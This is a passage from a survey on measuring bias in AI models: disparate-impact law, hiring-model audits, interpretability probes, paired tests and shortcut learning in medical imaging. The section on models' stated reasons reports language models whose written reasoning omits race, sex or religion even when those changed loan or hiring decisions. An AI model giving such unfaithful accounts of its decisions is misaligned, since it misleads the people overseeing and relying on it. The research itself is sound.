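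The health programme looks like a strong case of disparate impact, because race was not an input and a less discriminatory target was available. But it involved healthcare, not employment, so Title VII did not apply. Title VI forbids race discrimination in federally funded programmes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under it over disparate impact alone. Defendants scored by COMPAS face a similar obstacle, because an equal protection challenge under the Constitution generally requires proof of intentional discrimination. An employer may break employment law by using associations between jobs and sex to reject applicants, but a picture that shows the same stereotypes does not break it.

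If a developer uses race to adjust a model and correct a disparity, someone may raise the legal objection that the adjustment is itself disparate treatment. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think it usually is not. They cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that a developer may use race to decide which other factors a model should include. Courts have not settled how far this argument extends.

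The federal government has cut back its enforcement of disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds. Workers can still sue over disparate impact because Congress added it to Title VII in 1991, and none of these actions changed that law.

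A major current lawsuit concerns Workday, whose software screens job applications for many large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used the software. In 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers, even though it did not hire anyone for them. In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim of age discrimination. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminates.

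The table shows the legal position alongside the three definitions. It splits the last case into three because the answer depends on how a model's associations compare with real employment.

| Case | Spurious-factor definition | Wider statistical definition | Social definition | US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia networks | Biased | Biased | Not biased | No discrimination claim |
| Face analysis, 2018 | Not shown | Biased | Probably biased | Possible disparate impact, depending on use |
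| Health programme, 2019 | Biased only if a poor measure of illness counts as skewed data | Biased about illness, not about spending | Biased | Disparate impact, but hard for patients to sue |
| COMPAS | Possibly biased about crime, not shown for re-arrest | Biased about crime to an unknown degree, roughly calibrated for re-arrest | Biased | A constitutional claim generally needs proof of intent |
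| Jobs and sex: matches real figures | Not biased | Not biased | Biased if the figures reflect injustice or repeating them does harm | Depends on use |
| Jobs and sex: exaggerates | Biased if skewed data are the cause | Biased | Biased if it reinforces a stereotype | Depends on use |
| Jobs and sex: lags behind | Biased if the model is meant for the present | Biased | Biased if it preserves past exclusion | Depends on use |

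## How can one test whether a model really uses a factor?

The face analysis services made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, but the error rates don't show what in the photographs caused the mistakes. A model can produce a gap between groups without using group membership as a factor. Suppose a program accepts job applicants with at least five years of experience and rejects the rest, and 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have that much. Its acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for men, yet changing an applicant's sex would never change its decision. A model can also use sex without producing a gap. Suppose a second program requires five years from men but only four from women, and 20 of the women have between four and five years. It accepts 60 men and 60 women, but it would have rejected 20 of those women if they had been men.

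A model really uses a factor if its output changes because the factor changes. The most direct test is to change only that factor and see whether the output changes. Developers often start with indirect evidence instead, such as an explanation of the model's decision.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap scores each part of an image by its importance to a prediction. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others divide the output among the parts of the network that produced it, working back layer by layer to the pixels. In a well-known 2019 case, a heatmap for a model that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one of the two classes, so the researchers concluded that the model was using it as a shortcut.

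Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a conclusion is safe. They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. They put a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same uneven pattern but only 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both, which suggests that only the first group had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog.

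The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. For both groups of networks, five popular methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61 to 70 percent of the variation in that score, while the type of training explained 2 to 3 percent. Heatmaps for networks that had never seen a watermark gave it even more importance. Many of the heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model.

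Watermarks lowered the AUC of the networks trained without watermarks from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures. They therefore affected some outputs, and the heatmaps were not entirely wrong about these networks. But a heatmap can look the same whether a network has learned to use a mark as a shortcut or is only disturbed by an unfamiliar one.

Heatmaps can also miss a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training pictures. When it mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, the heatmap highlighted the sheep and could not show the cause, which was the missing patch. Other clues are in the picture, but people cannot see them. Networks can classify a person's sex and race from brain scans, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*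 (2025), but clinicians generally cannot identify the features that would let them do so reliably.

People can easily overlook even visible clues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some networks to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed the reliance by adding the clue to other images and checking that the prediction changed. In a study with 200 people, none of the three kinds of explanation they tried helped participants spot an unreliable model unless someone had told them what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more favourable results, because heatmaps did contain information that distinguished models with shortcuts from models without them, though people could not perceive some of it.

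Heatmaps can still suggest what to test. In the Covid-19 collection described earlier, they led physicians to notice the children's shoulders and then check where the images came from.

### A model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) compared this reasoning with the factors that changed the models' decisions. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one factor, and examined the pairs in which the decision changed.

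In one pair of loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. It did not give religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision had changed.

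Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found that a model's explanations can omit factors that affect its hiring decisions. They examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the details signalling race or sex changed. None of the model's explanations acknowledged either factor.

A model that mentions a factor may not be using it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 percent. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark doesn't show whether the details affected the decision, so stated reasons need the same check as heatmaps.

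### Probes

Researchers can also look inside a model. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict a factor from the model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it processes a case. If a probe can tell men's résumés from women's using only these numbers, they contain information about sex. But the rest of the network may ignore that information. Suppose a network summarises each applicant with one number for skill and another for sex, and then calculates

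score = 1 × skill + 0 × sex

A probe could detect the applicant's sex perfectly even if sex never affects the score. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes detected a property with high accuracy even though the model's task did not require that property.

A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the factor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that works by detecting how common a word is. A powerful probe can also memorise its examples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's 2019 check for this, which trains another probe on labels assigned to words at random. If a probe is right 97 percent of the time with the real labels and 92 percent with the random ones, its high accuracy is little evidence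 of how the model represents language.

Researchers have to remove the information to find out whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes a property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change. Any damage could make predictions worse, so the researchers also delete the same amount of information at random for comparison. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's performance depended on it.

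Removing a factor cleanly is difficult. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) explains that the removal must be complete, because the model can use whatever is left, and selective, because removing something else may also change the predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* therefore holds that if the model works as well as before, it did not need the factor, but a drop in performance doesn't prove that the factor mattered.

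Researchers can also push a model's activations in a chosen direction. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, averaged a model's activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. They treated the difference as a direction for expertise. Pushing the smallest of their three models in this direction raised the share of job candidates it accepted from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and pushing it the opposite way lowered the share to 24.8 percent.

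They also report that a user's stated race or sex shifted the activations along this direction, usually without changing how complex the model's answers were. This evidence is weaker, because a caption in the paper says there were no significant differences by race or gender. Even if the shift is real, it may be smaller than the one the researchers chose for the hiring test, and too small to change a decision.

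### Changing only the name

In a paired test, researchers give a model two versions of a case that differ only in the factor being tested and compare the outputs. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them matched résumés with different names.

Gao and colleagues applied the method to 14 language models from eight providers. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. A name can convey more than race, so the test shows reliance on names more directly than reliance on race.

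Each model saw one candidate at a time, together with the firm, job title, location and posting date. It had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers set the models to choose their likeliest answer, which removes most of the randomness. They then calculated the gap in percentage points:

gap = [P(yes | White-coded name) − P(yes | Black-coded name)] × 100

The gap between the two rates depends only on the discordant pairs, in which the two candidates get different answers, because pairs with the same answer add equally to both rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-coded candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded candidate in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

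McNemar's test shows whether such a split could easily arise by chance. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be equally likely to favour either candidate, so about 698 would favour each. With b discordant pairs in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value near 185.6 practically never. The four pairs for each posting are not independent, but the conclusion held when Gao and colleagues accounted for this.

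The table shows the results for all 14 models. Positive gaps favour White-coded or male names, and negative gaps favour Black-coded or female ones. The test for sex used 48,048 pairs per model.

| Model | Year of release | Only the White-coded name accepted | Only the Black-coded name accepted | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
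| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
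| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, not in 2024 as Gao and colleagues state. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names and four had no significant race gap. Among the nine, the results for Gemini and Grok could be due to chance because the researchers tested so many models. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

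A model can respond to names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences almost cancelled out. It accepted about 13 percent of candidates, so roughly 45 percent of those it accepted had an otherwise identical counterpart whom it rejected.

Some of those differences may be noise, because a model can answer the same request differently even at these settings. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by running every request twice. Across nearly a million résumé summaries from four models, changing the name altered the wording slightly more than repeating the request did, but no group gained a consistent advantage. Names can therefore affect individual applicants without producing a gap between groups.

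### What caused the reversal?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that this further training explains their results. They propose that the 2023 model reproduced a preference for White applicants from its initial data, that later training overcorrected this preference, and that more recent methods have brought some models closer to neutrality. If they are right, developers can introduce a bias opposite to the one in the initial data.

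The researchers infer this cause from the pattern across models without testing it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after the further training. The 14 models also differ in size, initial training data and maker, and only one dates from 2023. The two Llama models came out four months apart and had race gaps of −3.01 and −0.16 points, so models of the same generation can differ by more than the gap that supposedly distinguishes the earlier generation.

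### When a pair differs in more than one way

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) seems to contradict the finding that most later models favour women. The study turned each of 2,484 résumés into 12 versions, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Differences between ethnic groups varied more from model to model.

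However, the men's and women's versions differed in more than names, titles and pronouns. For example, a man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés and made four versions of each, combining each identity with each style of wording. The table shows how much male identity and male-coded wording raised the salary estimates in the ordinary-recruiter role.

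| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The identity effect for GPT-4o-mini is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. In the senior-expert role, only Llama showed a significant identity effect.

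GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test, but the men's salary advantage in this experiment came from the wording, so the two results do not conflict. DeepSeek's results still appear to conflict, because it favoured women for interviews but estimated higher salaries for men even with identical wording. The studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek. A model could also respond to sex differently when choosing candidates than when setting pay, so a paired test shows reliance on a factor only for the output it measures.

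### When irrelevant features distort the score

Many bias tests for models that answer questions about images compare photographs of different women and men instead of using pairs. The model answers a question about each photograph, such as whether the person could become a teacher. The bias score is the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model answers "yes".

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, showed that the photographs also differ in ways unrelated to the person. They trained classifiers to guess the person's sex from one aspect of a picture. Across four benchmarks, the classifiers guessed correctly 71 to 81 percent of the time from only a list of the objects in the picture, and 58 to 66 percent of the time from only the background, with the person blacked out. A model that responded only to objects or backgrounds could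 therefore seem to respond to sex.

The researchers then altered these features and measured the scores again. Hiding a random 10 percent of the objects changed the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20 percent. On one benchmark, slightly blurring the background changed its score by 166 percent. On another, hiding objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

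The largest percentages can make a small change look dramatic. For example, going from a 1-point gap in favour of men to a 0.66-point gap in favour of women is a change of 166 percent. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the original gaps came from objects and backgrounds. But a score that changes this much when the people in the photographs stay the same is a poor basis for ranking models by gender bias. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each score with its sensitivity to such changes.

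### When a simple prompt hides a gap

The result of a paired test can depend on the part of the prompt that both versions share. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and sex, and told the models not to discriminate. When the prompt described the task only briefly, the gaps in interview rates were small. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points.

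Further changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. The gaps in the commercial models disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, though those phrases might have explained why the gaps favoured Black candidates.

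A preference could be easier to detect under a strict standard than a lenient one. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, points out that a small influence can change the decision only for a candidate near the threshold. If a program adds 2 points to some candidates' scores and the pass mark is 50, it changes the outcome only for those who would otherwise have scored 48 or 49. A harder task may put more candidates in that range. This would fit the effect of the 10 percent rule, but it is a conjecture and doesn't explain why a description of the company had an effect.

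Given these results, finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one. A clear gap in a well-matched test shows that the model relies on whatever differs within the pairs. If no gap appears, one could still appear with other prompts, and an employer's actual prompt may be quite different from those tested.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also changed the factor inside four open models, whose activations they could inspect and alter. They first ran each model on short artificial scenarios about White and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between these averages, after scaling, gives a direction u along which activations vary with race. For any activation v, the projection ⟨v, u⟩ measures its position along that direction. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. While the model judges a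 résumé, the edit replaces v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the average projection is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so b is 2. The edit moves activations at 2.8 and 0.9 to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit at every layer, along with a similar one for sex.

The edit tests whether a gap depends on the edited direction. In the realistic settings, it reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. It also helped to interpret a test with anonymous résumés. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to these résumés, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The two pairs of colleges could differ in prestige as well as race, but an edit that the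 researchers had built from unrelated scenarios about race also reduced this gap.

That is good evidence that the models inferred race from the colleges, but not proof, because the direction could also include other things that correlate with race. Editing a random direction, as in *Amnesic Probing*, would help check whether any disturbance of the model closes the gap. This is less likely because, in settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

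The edit reduced bias where instructions had failed, but its effect on general performance depended on the model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 percent, and Gemma-3 12B's fell from 73.2 to 69.5 percent. A simpler edit that set the projection to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

An edit like this removes a model's justified reliance on a factor as well as its unjustified reliance. That may be acceptable for race in hiring, but not for age in diagnosing an enlarged heart.

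Some information about the factor may also survive an edit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests edits designed to switch the gender represented in the language model Llama-2-7B. After three standard edits, new probes recovered the original gender 89 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before any edit. These edits push activations towards the opposite gender instead of a midpoint, so the figures may not apply to Karvonen and Marks's method.

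*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes evidence that a model could learn to use the information that remains after an edit from evidence that it already does. Further training could still bring that information back into use, so a developer who relies on the edit should repeat the paired tests, with realistic prompts, whenever the model changes.

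## How can one test whether a factor holds outside the training data?

A paired test can show that a hiring model responds to names even if nobody knows which candidates would have done the job well. Testing whether a model's reliance on a factor is warranted requires cases with known outcomes, because the answer depends on how the factor is related to the outcome in the target population.

If the factor is recorded, a developer can check its link to the outcome without using the model. In the earlier example of a clinic whose sick patients were unusually old, a representative sample would show how much the model should rely on age. But an image model may use factors that nobody has recorded, so developers usually test the model's performance instead. They can try it at a new site, test it on groups that don't fit the correlation between the factor and the outcome, or retrain it on data in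 which that correlation is stronger or absent.

### Testing at a new site

If a model relies on a correlation that exists only in its training data, it should do worse at a site without that correlation. A large fall in performance at a new site is evidence that at least one of the model's factors doesn't hold there, although it doesn't show which. Steady performance is evidence that the factors do hold, at least at sites like the new one.

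DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on a mixture of X-rays that was common at the time. The 408 images of Covid-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 images without it came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the disease in this data. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

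A fall like this can have other causes, and the researchers tested several. The gap was just as large with simpler models. The task might also have changed, because images chosen for publication probably show visible signs of Covid-19. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Source-specific clues were therefore the best remaining explanation.

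Some of the performance that remained on outside data may have come from clues other than the lungs. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sites, and either could have helped if it correlated with Covid-19 at both. DeGrave and colleagues call such clues shortcuts, but relying on them would be statistically warranted if the correlation also held in the target population. The better objection is that they are irrelevant, since a doctor already knows the patient's sex and orders an X-ray to learn about the lungs.

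Testing a model at one new site gives limited evidence about how it will perform at others. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026), a study of models that grade liver scarring, treats each scanner in turn as the unseen site and fixes the measure of success in advance. The site also has to be new to the model. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, could not use one collection of X-rays as an independent test of a model called CheXficient because the model's developers had already used it. The audit also trained a standard image network, which was almost perfect on held-out X-rays from its own source but much worse on two outside collections.

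A model can also keep its overall performance at a new site while its errors shift towards one group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on other collections. Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but those that were fair in Boston were not reliably fair elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In a separate example, a model from California wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate, but in Boston this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

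### Estimating the fall without a new site

Developers often have no data from another hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose an estimate for this situation. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each X-ray, the readings of each heart recording or the letters of each clinical note. A doctor can no longer interpret the result, and only crude properties such as the mixture of light and dark pixels remain. If a new model trained on the scrambled data can still predict the diagnosis, the researchers attribute its success to the way hospitals collected the data. They then estimate the AUC at a new site as

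estimated AUC = AUC on normal data − AUC on scrambled data + 0.5

where 0.5 is the score for guessing. For one collection of X-rays, this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, and the model's actual AUC on an outside collection was 0.73. Across 13 datasets, models averaged 0.87 on data from their own source and 0.68 on outside data, while the average estimate was 0.64.

The method did badly on heart recordings, predicting 0.52 when the model reached 0.70. One of the two conditions in that test was a thickened heart muscle, which tends to produce higher voltages. Scrambling a recording keeps its voltages, so the formula may have subtracted a genuine sign of disease. The method can also miss a shortcut that depends on shape, like the letter R on an X-ray, because scrambling destroys the shape. The estimate is useful as a warning, but it can't replace a test at another hospital.

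### Different patients or a failed link?

A model can do worse at a new site even if every link it relies on still holds. Suppose it is right for 90 percent of patients under 70 and 70 percent of older ones. If 80 percent of patients at the original hospital are under 70, its accuracy there is 86 percent. At a new hospital where only 20 percent are under 70, its overall accuracy falls to 74 percent, although its accuracy within each age group is unchanged.

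Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, recommend separating these effects by weighting the new patients to resemble the original ones. In the example, each younger patient would count four times and each older one a quarter, and the accuracy would return to 86 percent. If it stayed well below that, the model might have fitted its training data too closely, or the link between the patients' characteristics and the outcome might differ in the new patients. Only the second explanation would be evidence against a factor. Weighting can adjust only for characteristics that the hospitals have recorded.

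The right response to the 74 percent depends on the target population. If the developer intends the model for the original hospital, poor results on unfamiliar patients matter less, especially if software can flag such patients. If the new hospital wants to use the model, those patients are part of the target population. Azizmalayeri and colleagues identify unfamiliar patients with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the original records and makes larger errors on records unlike them. They applied the method to predictions of death after a heart valve operation in the Netherlands. In some settings where the model did poorly overall, it still worked as well as before for certain groups. It also failed for certain groups in other settings where its overall result was acceptable.

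### Groups where the factor and the outcome disagree

Cases that break the training pattern, such as cows on sand, give more specific evidence. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests each model on three sets of images. The original set is as the dataset's creators supplied it. In the balanced set, the factor and the label are uncorrelated, and in the inverted set, 95 percent of the images show combinations that were rare in training. The table applies similar tests to the earlier example of cows and camels, where the original set has the same skew as the training pictures.

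| Rule | Original | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A steep decline from left to right is evidence that the model relies on the background. The reliance may still be warranted, because the target population may resemble the original set. The factor fails the test only if the model does badly on a mixture that matches its intended use.

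A model may also do worse on the rare group for reasons other than reliance on the factor. Camels on grass might stand further from the camera, or a disease might look different in groups of patients who seldom get it. Retraining helps to rule out such explanations, because the developer can change only the correlation in the training data and keep the test cases the same.

### Retraining with a different correlation

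A developer can remove the correlation between a factor and the outcome from the training data, retrain the model and test both versions on a sample of the target population. If the new version does better, that is evidence that the factor does not hold outside the training data. If it does worse, the factor probably provided useful information. If nothing changes, the original model may not have relied on the factor much.

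Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tried this with handwritten digits under a strip of red or blue noise. They trained some networks on data where the colour was strongly correlated with the label and others on balanced data, then tested both on images where colour and label were unrelated. The networks trained on correlated data had an average accuracy of 71.7 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 38.0 percent, compared with 88.0 and 83.6 percent for those trained on balanced data.

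Balancing the data can also fail to improve accuracy when the factor is a problem. In another version, the researchers added a green cross whose position was correlated with both the colour and the label. After they balanced the data for colour alone, worst-group accuracy was 55.5 percent. In a harder version, the strip was one colour if either the label or a hidden factor had the value 1, and the other colour if both were 0. Balancing the label against the hidden factor leaves four equally common combinations, and a rule that uses only the strip's colour is still right for three of them. Worst-group accuracy was zero. A developer shouldn't conclude that a suspected factor is harmless because retraining brings no improvement.

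Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, used retraining to study sex and peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that reduces blood flow to the limbs. Their calf images of 147 people were made with photoacoustic tomography, which sends light into the body and records the resulting sound waves. Each training set contained 24 women and 24 men, and half of these 48 people were ill. The researchers varied how many of the ill people were women and how many were men. In the balanced set, 12 women and 12 men were ill. In the most extreme set, all the men and none of the women were ill.

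The AUC of the models trained on the extreme set fell by 0.21 on balanced test data, so the models ranked about 21 more of every 100 pairs of an ill and a healthy person in the wrong order. The models trained on balanced data performed consistently on every test set. Greater skew in the training data also generally widened the gap in missed diagnoses, to the disadvantage of women.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is uncertain because only 40 people were available for testing. Even the balanced models' AUC of 0.79 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.94. In the extreme set, sex perfectly predicted disease, so no model could have separated the two using only those images and labels.

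Knopp and colleagues accept that sex is a legitimate consideration in diagnosing the disease. Suppose men in the target population are twice as likely as women to have it, as in the training set with 16 ill men and 8 ill women. Guessing that every man is ill and every woman is healthy would be right for 67 percent of that set but only 50 percent of a balanced one. A similar drop in accuracy on balanced data would show that a model used sex, but not that it was wrong to use it.

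### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

These experiments change the data. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, also change how much information about age a model retains, and check whether its unfairness changes too. Their main example is a model that detects effusion, an abnormal build-up of fluid around the lungs, on NIH chest X-rays. The test has five steps:

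1. Train the model to detect effusion.
2. Freeze its internal features and train a probe to predict age from them. The probe's average error was 11.9 years. A network trained directly on age had an error of 6.4 years, and always guessing the average age gave 13.6.
3. Measure how the model's true and false positive rates vary with age. The researchers fit a logistic curve to each rate and average the absolute slopes. Zero means no steady trend with age. A value of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a positive result by about 1.1 per decade, or divides them by that amount.
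4. Train many new models to predict both effusion and age, with a setting that makes the age task push information about age into the shared features or out of them. The team used 25 values of the setting and trained five models at each, 125 in all.
5. Discard models with an AUC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness of the remaining models.

Here, a negative correlation between a model's error in predicting age and its unfairness indicates a shortcut. A larger error means that the model retains less information about age. If that information causes the unfairness, models with larger errors should be fairer.

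Brown and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the data. They made the biased version mainly by dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and the balanced version by matching the ages of the two groups.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness | Probability of so strong a correlation by chance |
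|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The correlation was strongest in the data where the researchers had built in the largest age gap, and it was not significant in the balanced data. This is good evidence that the method responds to the problem it is meant to detect.

The experiment also shows why a probe alone is not enough. Among models whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, average unfairness was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data. The second group was 24 times as unfair, although both retained similar amounts of information about age. The amount of information a model encodes about a trait is a misleading sign of unfairness mainly when comparing models trained on different data. Among models trained on the same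 data, Yang and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.82 between how well a model's features predict a trait and how unfair the model is. Brown and colleagues also compare models trained on the same data in the last step of their test.

Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), using X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The correlation was 0.469. It is positive because they measured the encoding of race by the probe's AUC, which rises when a model encodes more information, whereas the error in predicting age falls. Some of the altered models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, which strengthens the case that the original's use of race was unwarranted.

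They also tested a skin model that was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. People with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model retained a lot of information about age. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.177 and was not statistically significant. Acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have included too few older patients with acne.

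This is weak evidence against a shortcut. The correlation for acne, −0.177, is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays, and with about a hundred models in each calculation, chance could easily produce the difference. Significance also depends on how many models the team trains, and the same correlation would have been significant with 250. Brown and colleagues say that their test detects whether a shortcut is statistically present, not how strong it is, so the acne result is better described as inconclusive.

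### Does an unfair effect make a factor a shortcut?

Earlier tests generally treated any effect of a suspect trait as spurious, which doesn't work for age, because ageing contributes to many diseases. Brown and colleagues therefore redefine a shortcut as an effect of the trait that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable.

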